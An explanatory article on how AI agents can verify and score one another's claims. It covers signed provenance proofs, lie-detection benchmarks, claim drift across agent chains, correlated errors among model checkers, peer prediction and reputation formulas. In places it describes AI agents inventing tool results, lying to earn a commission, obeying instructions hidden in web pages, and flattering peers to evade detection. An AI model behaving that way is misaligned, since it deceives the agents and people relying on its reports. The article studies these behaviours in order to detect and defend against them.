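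Proof that A visited the page would rule out one kind of false claim, in which A reports on a page it never looked at. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. B would still have to judge the figure of 400 and the 0.9 label by A's credibility record.

Ghosh contrasts PCM with another 2026 design, Notarized Agents, in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt. A receipt that included the stock figure would give B the supplier's own statement, but the supplier would have to agree to issue one, whereas PCM needs no cooperation from the supplier.

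B also has to trust whoever runs the signer, because anyone who holds the signer's key can forge messages, approvals and log entries. If A's own firm runs the signer, the firm that profits from a false claim also controls the evidence for it. PCM therefore protects B well against an agent that invents results or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, but poorly against a dishonest company. Protecting B from the company would require an independent party to run both the signer and the executor.

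#### How many lies got through

To test the protocol, Ghosh generated 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of these, 712 were lies. They fell into 16 kinds, including invented events, failures presented as successes, edited log entries, repeated messages and widened grants. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had happened, and compared PCM with models of what existing protocols let a receiver check.

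| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the message (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Signed A2A agent card | 712 |
| Sender's signature on each web request, with a check for repeats | 682 |
| Proof that the cited records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment mandates (AP2) | 504 |
| The previous three checks together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

Requiring proof that a record is in a trusted log catches forged records, but not genuine records attached to claims they do not support. Payment mandates show who authorised a purchase, so they catch many false claims of approval but no lies about tests, hosts or files. PCM did better mainly because, for each kind of claim, it specifies which log entries can prove the claim and who must have written them.

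The ten lies that PCM accepted all used stale evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. A stock claim would have the same weakness if A proved that it visited the page at nine, but the units sold at ten. B can refuse evidence above a certain age, but this only shortens the period in which something could have changed. For a later version, Ghosh has designed a form of evidence that would include every later log entry from the sender's session.

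The verifier marked 76 of the 78 honest claims as proven. The other two involved websites that answered with a "page not found" error. The agent had reached the host, but the log recorded a failed call, so the verifier rejected the claim. Before the first run, Ghosh had set targets of no accepted lies and at least 99% of honest claims proven, and PCM missed both.

On the first run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, 13 of them for reasons other than stale evidence. In one case, the receiver accepted a $50 request backed by a $5 approval. Other accepted lies used an internet address with a leading zero, which the verifier and the computer read as different addresses. Ghosh fixed both faults, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The final acceptance rate of 1.4% is good evidence that the known faults are gone, but it may understate how often an attacker looking for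 new ones would succeed. Ghosh also devised the categories of lies, modelled the existing protocols from their specifications after seeing PCM's results, and ran everything on one computer.

The proofs are small and quick to check. A message with one proven claim takes 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without proof, and a receiver can check it in about a millisecond. The sender waits about a second for a checkpoint that covers its latest entries. Ordinary software checks the proof, so B's language model never has to read it. Running the signer and executor, and getting trading partners to trust them, would probably take more work than sending and checking proofs, but Ghosh did not measure that.

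### Carrying a claim's support along a chain

PCM can show what A did, but C may change A's claim when summarising it for B. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) measured how much claims change in this way and whether attached provenance reduces the damage.

The experiment used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents in turn. In one condition, an agent received only the previous agent's text and wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next. In the other, each agent received and returned a structured record containing the claim, its support status, source and evidence, and the agents it had passed through. No agent received new evidence.

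Cao and Dou ran both conditions on five small open models, first with the same model at all five stages, then with all five models chained in a fixed order. They used another language model to compare the final text with the original claim, and counted the two as equivalent if each implied the other.

| After five agents | Same model, text only | Same model, with provenance | Five models, text only | Five models, with provenance |
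|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 63% | 97% | 31% | 96% |
| Kept the claim but added information | 15% | under 1% | 29% | under 1% |
| Contradicted the original | 11% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Average share of the text that was unsupported new detail | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

The improvement is very large, but provenance may not be the only cause. Agents in the text-only condition wrote a new summary each time, while the others filled in a field for the claim, which may have encouraged them to copy it. Cao and Dou leave separate tests of the record's parts to later work. The fixed order of the models also makes it hard to tell whether mixing them does harm in itself. In the text-only chain, the equivalent share fell from 79% to 42% at the fourth stage, where Mistral took over, and either the model or its position could be responsible.

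In the five-model chain, Mistral returned the complete record only 65% of the time. The next model, Granite, scored 99.9%, but the test compares each model's output only with what that model received, so Granite's score doesn't show that the record had stayed complete through every earlier stage.

Cao and Dou's framework lets B see that a claim is unsupported and decide not to order, but it doesn't verify or block claims. If the records from C and D both name A as the origin, B knows that it has one report, not two. The history would also help B decide whom to blame if the claim proved false. All this assumes cooperative agents, since a dishonest one could change "unsupported" to "supported" unless another party had signed the record.

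### What existing records of agent activity lack

Many developers already log what their agents do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on such logs and on tracing the evidence behind an agent's output. It points out that a log can show what influenced an answer without showing what supports it. For example, a false note in A's memory might lead A to report 400 units, but the note gives B no reason to believe that figure.

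The survey also distinguishes links by how they are recorded. A's software can log that A opened the inventory page. A can declare that the page supports its claim, as a model does when it generates a citation. A person or another model can also read the page and judge whether it supports the claim. Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own declaration the weakest, since a source may be relevant to a claim without supporting it.

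More detailed logging would not solve this. No log directly records that a page supports a claim, because somebody has to compare the two. An ordinary log also cannot show whether the page affected A's answer. A developer would have to run A again without the page to see whether its answer changed.

Wang and colleagues found three main gaps in existing work. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several practical uses, such as checking claims, enforcing safety rules and recovering from errors. None of the 25 benchmark entries they catalogued tests the whole chain, from the original evidence through tools and memory to the final action. The descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed mention no protection against later edits to the log. The last gap matters most to B, because A's firm would normally hold A's log. PCM's signed log is one attempt to fill it.

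Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how complete a log is, since the missing part is unrecorded. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test system that records everything and comparing their ordinary logs with that record. The survey grew by following citations from fifteen starting works, so it may have missed systems that do protect their logs.

### Where proof runs out

Even perfect proof of where a message came from doesn't show that the source was right. The supplier's page may show 400 units in stock because nobody has entered yesterday's sales. A could then prove exactly what the page said, and B would still order parts that have already been sold.

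*AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, calls this a failure of input integrity, as distinct from errors in processing or storing data. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, leading to a fatal crash. They recommend signing sensor data, but a signature alone would only have confirmed which sensor produced the wrong reading. They also recommend different input channels that can check each other.

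The value of a proof depends on which errors it removes. Suppose that 75 of every 100 stock claims from A are true. Of the 25 false claims, 15 misreport the page and 10 correctly report a page that is wrong. With $200 to gain and $800 to lose, as before, B should not order without proof, because 0.75 is below its threshold.

Proof of what the page said would remove the 15 misreports. Of the remaining 85 claims, 75 (about 88%) would be true, so B should order every time. It would gain 75 × $200 − 10 × $800 = $7,000, which makes the proof worth up to $70 per claim. A perfect check of the warehouse would also remove the ten page errors and raise the gain to $15,000, or $150 per claim, which is $80 more than any proof about the page could provide.

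A phone call to the warehouse might catch some of the remaining errors, but a second website that copies its figures from the first would not.

### Attesting facts about the physical world

A supplier could settle the matter by showing B all its stock and sales records, but these may contain customer names and prices. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For example, the supplier might prove that its records show at least 400 unsold units while keeping the rest hidden.

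*Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes a plan to build such proofs for claims that AI agents make about physical goods. Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, announced the centre on his blog in October, and the centre published its own announcement in November. The centre's other partners are the non-profit SINE Foundation, the research group Ink & Switch and the startup Light Squares.

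The plan builds on an earlier paper, *Emission Impossible*, in which Kleppmann and a doctoral student showed how a data centre could prove to each customer how much carbon the customer's computing had emitted. They counted only emissions from electricity, not those from making the hardware. They have since worked on relaxing such assumptions and extending the method to other uses.

Kleppmann illustrates the general approach with a steel company that claims to use a low-carbon process. A laboratory can examine the steel to identify the process, but not to find out how much carbon went into producing the hydrogen and electricity. The company would instead build its proof from records that other parties hold:

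1. It downloads its bank transactions and uses a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that they really came from the bank's website.
2. It links each payment to a digital invoice that carries product and emissions data.
3. It combines these records in a zero-knowledge proof that it bought plenty of green hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke, the coal-based fuel that blast furnaces use.

The hydrogen and electricity suppliers would need similar proofs for what they sold. The steel company would also have to show that it was not reselling another producer's high-carbon steel. Emails, government registers of companies, signed sensor readings and inspectors' certificates could supply further evidence.

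A tool like TLSNotary could also prove that the supplier's website displayed the figure 400, which would fill the gap that PCM leaves in A's claim. B would still have to rely on the supplier to keep its website up to date.

The steel proof has weak points too. Proving that the company bought no coke is harder than proving that it bought hydrogen, because the proof would have to cover every bank account the company could have used to pay for coke. A buyer and seller could also agree to put false details on the invoice for a genuine payment. These tricks take more effort and more accomplices than typing a false sentence, so the evidence is stronger than the company's word, but it still depends on honest records.

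Secure hardware can also help prove where a message came from. In *Funded projects*, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, lists CCTI among the teams in Scaling Trust, its programme of nearly £50 million. Other teams are working on watermarks in robot movements and on data from automated manufacturing. ARIA explains that a hidden key inside a chip can prove that genuine hardware is running specified software. A warehouse camera with such a chip could sign its pictures, so B would know that nobody had altered them afterwards. But if someone held a photograph of full shelves in front of the lens, the camera would sign that picture too.

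CCTI has a £2.4 million grant and is still building its infrastructure. *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, on CCTI's website, hypothesizes that such proofs will let agents reach agreements that would otherwise fail. Kleppmann says the team is developing game-theoretic models to help agents decide when further evidence is worth obtaining. The team also plans to build prototypes with language models and measure how much the proofs help agents reach a deal when they do not trust each other.

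## Deciding that a claim was false and who is to blame

Even if A proves where its claim came from, B still has to find out whether the claim was true. B's credibility record for A consists of its verdicts on A's claims, so a wrong verdict distorts every later estimate of A's credibility. Some claims are much easier to settle than others.

| When B can settle the claim | Example | How B settles it |
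|---|---|---|
| Quickly and mechanically | "The supplier's page shows 400 units" | B's software opens the page |
| Late | "The parts will arrive by 1 March" | B waits until 1 March |
| Only if B acts on it | "The supplier will accept an order for 400 units today" | B places the order |
| Never | "The supplier would have refused a lower price" | Nobody can rerun the negotiation |

Late verdicts let false claims pile up. If A sends five claims a day and each takes four days to settle, B has received 20 claims before it learns whether the first was true.

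When B can check a claim only by acting on it, the claims it doesn't act on leave gaps in the record. B never places orders based on claims that A labels 0.7, so it cannot discover that they are true more than 70% of the time. A dishonest sender is even less likely to be caught when its claim discourages B from acting. If A falsely says that a rival supplier has run out of stock, B shops elsewhere and never discovers the lie.

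A receiver that acts on a claim can still misjudge whether it was true. The supplier may have had 400 units on Tuesday morning and sold them by noon, or the carrier may have lost them. If one in ten shipments is lost, a sender whose stock claims are true 95% of the time will appear right only about 86% of the time.

### Lies, honest errors and negligent falsehoods

Suppose the 400 units never existed. B sees the same missing delivery whatever led A to report them. A might have seen 40 on the page and reported 400 to earn a commission. It might have correctly read 400 on a page that the supplier had failed to update. Or it might have relied on a three-week-old copy when it could easily have checked the current page.

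In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define a *lie* by an AI system as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. A *negligent falsehood* is a statement that was unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. They would not penalise an *honest error*, which is a false statement that the available information supported. By these definitions, the commission-seeking report is a lie, the stale copy is a negligent falsehood, and the supplier's outdated page led to an honest error.

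They recommend a rule against negligent falsehoods, which would cover both the lie and the stale copy. An evaluator applying it would ask what the system could have known and ignore why it made the statement. A rule against insincerity would require evidence of what the system believed, and a developer who wanted to deceive people could build a system whose beliefs nobody can interpret. A system could also escape that rule by sincerely believing convenient falsehoods. Large systems raise a further problem, because one part of A might read 40 while the part that writes to B receives 400, just as a company's spokesperson may honestly repeat something that her colleagues know to be false.

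Evans and colleagues suggest testing for negligence by putting other AI systems in the situation where the false statement was made. Their example is a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. If nearly all comparable systems would make a more accurate claim or admit that they did not know, the statement was negligent. The test should not be more lenient for weak systems, because companies could then escape blame by deploying them. Evans and colleagues also recognise that systems with similar incentives may all make the same false statement, in which case the test would not count it as negligent.

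### Who controls the verdicts

Somebody has to decide which statements were false, and Evans and colleagues worried that political interests might capture that role for censorship or propaganda. A commercial equivalent would be a marketplace that sells its own parts and also rules on rival sellers' claims about their stock. Mistakes could also become entrenched unintentionally if evaluators follow precedent or rely on AI systems that they certified as truthful.

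Proposed safeguards include treating many verdicts as provisional, reversing a penalty if the claim later proves true, and letting AI systems state unpopular views with suitable caveats. One group would find it harder to control several evaluating bodies than a single one, but adding bodies makes it more likely that some group captures at least one.

### Several sources and one bad result

Suppose B orders three kinds of part, relying on A, C and D for one each, and learns only that two-thirds of the order arrived. *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (Klos and La Poutré, 2004) studied how to divide credit and blame when a receiver sees only an overall score like this.

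Their rule uses the overall score π, the share of the result that was right. For each source whose claim B followed, B adds π to its count of correct claims and 1 − π to its count of incorrect ones. For each source whose claim B rejected, B swaps the two amounts. Here A, C and D each receive two-thirds of a correct claim and one-third of an incorrect one, although two were right and one was wrong.

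The rule distinguishes good sources from bad ones only if B varies its sources or they contradict each other. If B always followed A, C and D together, their records would stay identical. Suppose that A and C are always right, D is right half the time, and on alternate orders B replaces D with E, which is always right. D's score settles near 0.83, A's and C's near 0.92, and E's near 1. The ranking is correct, but D's score is above B's threshold of 0.8 even though D is right only half the time. B can use these scores to choose between sources but not as probabilities in its formula.

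Klos and La Poutré tested the rule in a simulation of 50 truthful agents that sometimes misread their surroundings. Each had to report three yes-or-no facts. Agents that could see only one of the three and had no contact with others got 67% right, as expected from one known fact and two guesses. With reports from both neighbours, they reached about 95%. Adding more sources lowered the score, because conflicting reports made it harder to work out who had contributed what. Performance fell sharply when agents passed on their revised opinions instead of their original observations, since each agent then had to judge sources whose reports kept changing.

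#### When A repeats C's error

Suppose C wrongly tells A that the supplier has 400 units, and A passes this to B, naming C as its source. Whether B should blame A depends on what A asserted. If A wrote "C reports 400 units; I have not checked", its statement was true, and the false claim belongs only in C's record. If A wrote "the supplier has 400 units, 0.9, source: C", it vouched for the claim, so B should record a false claim at 0.9 against A as well as the false claim against C.

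Whether A was also negligent depends on what it knew about C. Evans and colleagues would excuse a speaker misled by another source if the speaker had good reason to believe that source. If 57 of C's last 60 stock claims were true, A's figure of 0.9 was reasonable. If C was right only six times in ten, A should have checked the claim or given a lower figure. C may have been negligent too, but B can pursue that only if the provenance record proves what C said.

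If A vouched for a false claim that it got from C, B should count the error in A's record even if A was blameless, but base any penalty on A's conduct. Naming C as the source shouldn't always excuse A, because A's principal could then set up C to invent falsehoods for A to quote. But it should sometimes help A, since otherwise A would have little reason to disclose C, and B might not notice that A and D had both repeated C's error.

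### Agreement among other agents

When B cannot observe the facts, it may ask other agents whether A was right. This fails if most of them make the same mistake. Suppose the supplier's page shows "40 (10)", meaning 40 units with delivery in ten days, but A and almost every other language model read it as 40 boxes of ten. Only agent F correctly reports 40 units. A majority vote would mark A's claim true and F's false.

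Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept 8.8%.

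Choosing checkers from different model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within them). With another type, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so B should consider a checker's accuracy before its family.

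B also cannot assume that models from different developers are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although its authors knew of no publicly stated link between the two. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

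Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. With k judges and an average error correlation r, the number of effectively independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)r). For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of the questions divided the human annotators, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

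More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which measured 67 models, gives part of the reason. No method of voting or choosing between models can succeed when every model is wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

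Asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for a panel. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 50 answers from GPT-4.1, now an old model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

#### Catching contradictions

B can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. It asks each checker whether the supplier has at least 400 units and, separately, whether it has fewer than 400. Exactly one of these statements is true, so if both checkers accept both statements, they have accepted the same falsehood.

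Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method that uses only unlabelled answers can establish a higher minimum rate of shared error than this check does. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but the minimum established by the check was only 2% to 11%. The check would miss the misread page entirely, because the checkers would consistently accept "at least 400" and reject "fewer than 400".

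### Later consensus

B could also wait for independent reviewers to examine A's evidence. *Trust via Reputation of Conviction* (Iyengar, 2026) proposes basing a source's reputation on its *conviction*, the probability that its position matches the consensus the reviewers eventually reach. Because the reviewers see the evidence before deciding, a source can gain credit for correcting a mistaken majority.

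Each past claim counts +1 if the later consensus agreed with the source and −1 if it did not, multiplied by the weight

w = (1 − H(a))(1 − H(b)).

Here a is the probability that the consensus holds the claim true without the source's evidence, and b is the probability with that evidence. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty, from 0 at certainty to 1 at even odds. If A's evidence moves the probability from 0.1 to 0.95, the weight is 0.53 × 0.71, and A gains 0.38. If the reviewers remain evenly split, the weight is zero and A neither gains nor loses, which is sensible while the claim is contested.

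However, the weight is also zero if opinion was evenly split *before* the source spoke, even if its evidence then settled the matter. A would get no credit for answering a question that nobody else could answer, although B would probably value that information most.

Iyengar acknowledges that systematic error can make the consensus wrong. If reviewers give "400 units" a probability of 0.95 both before and after hearing from F, F loses 0.51 even though it is right. In one version of the scheme, reviewers with better reputations get more weight, so agents that share the error would gain influence over later verdicts. The paper is theoretical and does not test how often this would happen.

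### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an agent for giving information that helps predict what other agents will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. An "expert" model estimates the probability of agent C's answer, then estimates it again after seeing agent A's answer. A's score is the logarithm of the later probability minus the logarithm of the earlier one, and neither answer is compared with the facts.

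Suppose the parts are equally likely to be in stock or not, and A and C each find out correctly nine times in ten, independently of each other. They agree 82% of the time. When A reports honestly, the expert raises its probability that C will give the same answer from 0.5 to 0.82, and A's average score is

0.82 ln(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 ln(0.18/0.5) = 0.22.

If the expert expects honesty, always saying "in stock" scores −0.26 on average, and always reporting the opposite of what it found scores −0.75.

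Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models share the same initial probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by being the only one to deviate. No other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. They prove an approximate version of this result for models with different initial probabilities, provided the group is large and varied enough. Neither proof covers models that collude.

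In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores. Scores produced with an expert model of only 135 million parameters restored most of the lost accuracy. Retraining on direct grades from a seven-billion-parameter judge worked less well. This is good evidence that a weak model can help detect deception by a stronger one.

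The misread page involves no deception, because A and the others sincerely believe the supplier has 400 units. With the probabilities above, A would score 0.49 when another agent also said 400, while F would score −1.02 for saying 40. F could do better by explaining how the others would misread the page, since that would help the expert predict their answers. But this would work only if F had room to explain and the expert understood the explanation.

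### Plausibility and the Reputation Game

B's cheapest option is to ask whether A's claim fits what B already believes. Suppose B thinks A tells the truth 80% of the time, but wrongly gives the supplier only a 10% chance of having the parts. A truthfully reports that they are in stock. If a lie would always state the opposite of the truth, B calculates the probability that A was honest as

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

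Suppose system B wrongly concludes that system A probably lied. If B records this as a verdict, it lowers A's credibility because of its own mistake and becomes less likely to believe A's next correction.

Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, studied what happens when a group judges messages in a similar way. Their agents follow explicit probability rules and are not language models. The agents talk in pairs about how honest each member of the group is, and each tells the truth with its own fixed frequency. A receiver considers the speaker's reputation and how far the message departs from the receiver's beliefs. If the message seems honest, the receiver accepts its content. Otherwise, the receiver mostly ignores the content and counts a lie against the speaker.

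The agents have little outside evidence. They know when they are lying, and most give themselves away in about 10% of their lies. A liar can therefore avoid detection by estimating what the receiver believes and sending a slightly altered version of that belief.

The most honest agent in a group of three often ended up looking quite dishonest, because its opinions differed so much from the others'. The Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics calls this the Cassandra syndrome in its account of the results, *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*. An agent that always lied could reliably pass for an honest friend by flattering the others. Praising itself to highly respected agents was riskier, but often earned it a very high reputation. Sometimes the others' praise convinced the liar of its own honesty, although it had registered each of its lies.

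These effects can occur without a deliberate manipulator. In *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation*, Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022) ran the game with 50 agents that used no special strategy. The mechanisms that led agents to agree with the group differed from those that made them well informed. In some runs, opinions froze, and lies went undetected only if they were close to what everyone already believed.

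Enßlin and colleagues warn that some effects may be artefacts of their modelling choices. B can also use deliveries to correct its beliefs, which the simulated agents cannot do, so the results apply most directly to claims that B can never settle. Judging claims by their plausibility would not help with the misread page either. If B's own model also read it as 400 units, B would find A convincing and F suspicious.

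### Checking a sample against the facts

B can limit the damage by checking some claims in ways that do not depend on other models' opinions, for example by phoning the warehouse. Evans and colleagues suggest evaluating most statements with a low-effort method that predicts what a thorough investigation would find, and investigating fully when the prediction is very uncertain. But an error shared by the checkers can make the prediction confident but wrong, so B should also investigate a random sample of the claims on which every checker agreed. If unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time, as in Kohli's panel, 32 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

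## Updating a source's credibility

Suppose B has settled ten of A's claims about stock and found eight true and two false. B could estimate A's reliability as 8/10, but the same method would give a perfect score to a sender with a single true claim, and no score at all to a stranger. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid both problems by adding one to each count:

estimate = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2).

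A stranger starts with a credibility of 1/2, and one true claim raises it to 2/3. A's record gives it 9/12 = 0.75, and one more error would lower that to 9/13, or 0.69. B places an order only when the sender's credibility is above 0.8, so a new sender first needs four true claims and no errors (5/6 = 0.83). B has to check those four claims in some cheaper way than placing an order.

The added 1s come from assuming that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each verdict then reshapes this flat curve into a *beta distribution*, and the formula gives its average. B can also use the curve to judge how far to trust the estimate. A sender with one true claim out of two and a sender with 100 out of 200 both score 0.5, but the chance that the true rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is about 30% for the first and over 99% for the second.

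A verdict can be split between the counts. If half the units arrive, B can add 0.5 to each. Jøsang and Ismail also give verdicts on valuable transactions more weight than verdicts on trivial ones.

### Forgetting old verdicts

ElSalamouny (2009) observes that each party in a beta model has a fixed success rate. An AI sender's rate can change suddenly if its developer replaces the underlying model. Jøsang and Ismail allow for changing rates by multiplying both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding a new verdict. With a factor of 0.9, A's counts of eight correct and two wrong shrink to 7.2 and 1.8. The new error makes them 7.2 and 2.8, and the estimate becomes 8.2/12, or 0.68, instead of the 0.69 it would be without forgetting.

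Forgetting matters much more when a long good record turns bad. Jøsang and Ismail consider a party that receives 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. B's estimates would be:

| After 25 true claims, followed by | Nothing forgotten | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 2 errors | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 6 errors | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 25 errors | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With a full memory, B stops ordering only after the sixth error, but with forgetting it stops after the second and avoids four losses of $800.

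Forgetting limits how much evidence B can accumulate. With a factor of 0.9, the sum of the two counts can never exceed ten, so even a perfect sender's estimate stays below 11/12, or about 0.92. With a factor of 0.5, the limit is 0.75, and B would never order from anyone. Forgetting also makes B overreact to chance errors. A sender that is steadily right nine times in ten has average counts of nine and one, which give an estimate of 0.83. A single error then lowers the estimate to 0.76, and B drops a sender it should have kept.

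The right factor depends on how quickly senders change, which B does not know in advance. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, replace the hand-picked factor with one that adjusts automatically. B treats the old record like a witness, giving it more weight the better it predicts A's latest results. They tested the method in simulations and on data from Amazon Marketplace, and found that it tracked parties that often changed their behaviour.

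### Rereading the label

The beta rule counts only whether a claim was right or wrong, so a false claim labelled 0.6 lowers A's credibility as much as a false claim labelled 0.99. B can use the labels by keeping a separate tally for each one. If A's 0.9 claims come true 70% of the time, B treats A's 0.9 as 0.7.

Suppose A labels 100 claims 0.9, of which 70 are true, and another 100 claims 0.99, of which 92 are true. A single beta estimate for all 200 is 163/202, or 0.81, which is just above B's threshold. B would order every time and earn only $2,000 in total, because its gains on the 0.99 claims would barely exceed its losses on the 0.9 claims. If B instead interprets each label by that label's own record, it orders only on the 0.99 claims and earns $12,000. Lowering A's general score to 0.79 would be worse still, because B would then stop ordering on the 0.99 claims too.

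The drawback is that each label's tally grows slowly. B can start from the label itself instead of from one half, for example by treating a label of 0.9 as if B had already seen nine true claims out of ten. The label then affects B's estimate a lot at first but very little later. After 20 real claims with 14 true, the estimate would be 23/30, or 0.77. After 200 with 140 true, it would be 0.71.

Rereading does not penalize A for overconfidence. This suits an honest sender that judges its own accuracy poorly, because B can still use its claims. It also means that A neither gains nor loses in the long run by inflating its labels. The method works worst just after A changes its habits, because B is still interpreting A's new labels based on how A used the old ones. Forgetting older evidence helps here too.

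### Separate records for separate subjects

Suppose A has been right on 45 of 50 claims about stock but only 5 of 10 about delivery dates. Combining the records gives an estimate of 51/62, or 0.82, so B would rely on A for both. Separate records give 0.88 for stock and 0.50 for delivery, so B would ask someone else about dates. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) recommends separate assessments because the best guide to how a party will meet an obligation is how it met similar ones.

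If B divides A's record too finely, for example by keeping separate records for stock of steel bolts and stock of brass bolts, most records will be nearly empty and their estimates will be close to one half. A reasonable compromise is to start each new subject at A's overall rate and give that rate less weight as verdicts on the subject accumulate.

### Using other receivers' records

B can also ask agent C how A has treated C. Teacy and colleagues have B do this only when it has little evidence of its own, because the harm from misleading reports can outweigh a small gain in accuracy. As in the test described above, B calculates the chance that A's true rate lies within some margin of B's estimate, and asks other agents if that chance is too low.

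If B believes C, it can add C's counts to its own. Suppose B has seen three true claims and one false one from A, and C reports 16 true and 4 false. B's own estimate is 0.67, and the combined one is 20/26, or 0.77. This assumes that C gathered its evidence itself.

Jøsang and Ismail discount C's report by C's own record as an adviser. If C's past advice was right R times and wrong S times, its report of r true and s false claims counts as 2Rr/D true and 2Rs/D false, where

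D = (S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R.

If an adviser had been right eight times and wrong twice, its report of 16 and 4 would be reduced to about 2.5 and 0.6, and B's estimate would be 0.71. The proportion stays the same, but the report has much less weight. A report from an unknown adviser has no weight.

#### TRAVOS

Teacy and colleagues judge an adviser more narrowly, by what happened after it gave similar opinions. C's report of 16 true and 4 false amounts to an opinion of 17/22, or 0.77. B sorts opinions into five bins, each 0.2 wide, and this one falls between 0.6 and 0.8. B then looks up every past case in which C gave an opinion in that bin and B later saw the result itself. If seven of ten such cases went well, B calculates a 54% chance that the true success rate after such opinions lies inside the bin, and uses this figure as C's accuracy.

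B then moves C's opinion towards complete ignorance, keeping 54% of its original distance from that point. The 0.77 becomes 0.65, and B widens the uncertainty around it by the same rule. C's 20 claims now count as about three true and one false. With 100 past cases and 70 good results, C's accuracy would be about 97%, and its report would count as roughly 18 claims. The adjustment also limits the influence of an adviser that reports thousands of invented claims, because it cuts very large counts the most.

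Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose reliability ran from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and 20 advisers. Some advisers were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied by reporting the opposite of what they had seen. They compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that ignores opinions far from the average.

When half the advisers lied, TRAVOS's errors shrank as the receiver gained experience with them, while the rival method's errors stayed constant. When all of them lied, both methods did worse than guessing 0.5 for every provider, though the lies affected TRAVOS less. The rival did slightly better when every adviser was merely noisy and the receiver had fewer than ten past dealings with each. When half the advisers lied and the receiver had only ten past dealings with each, a receiver that used TRAVOS to combine their advice with its own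 experience did worse for a while than one that used its experience alone. This did not happen with 20 dealings per adviser.

*A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) presents the two methods as a choice between assumptions. Filtering by the average works only if most advisers are accurate, while TRAVOS needs a long shared history with each adviser and does not discount old reports. TRAVOS also learns only to ignore an adviser that always reports the opposite of the truth, although a receiver that noticed the pattern could reverse the reports and find them as useful as an honest adviser's.

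The more certain an adviser was of a report that proves wrong, the more credibility it should lose. Suppose one adviser reports a single bad experience with a supplier, another reports 100, and the supplier turns out to be excellent. The 2011 method of Wang, Hang and Singh treats the second report as more certain because it rests on more experiences, so it counts the first adviser's mistake as a quarter of an error and the second's as almost a whole one.

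#### EigenTrust

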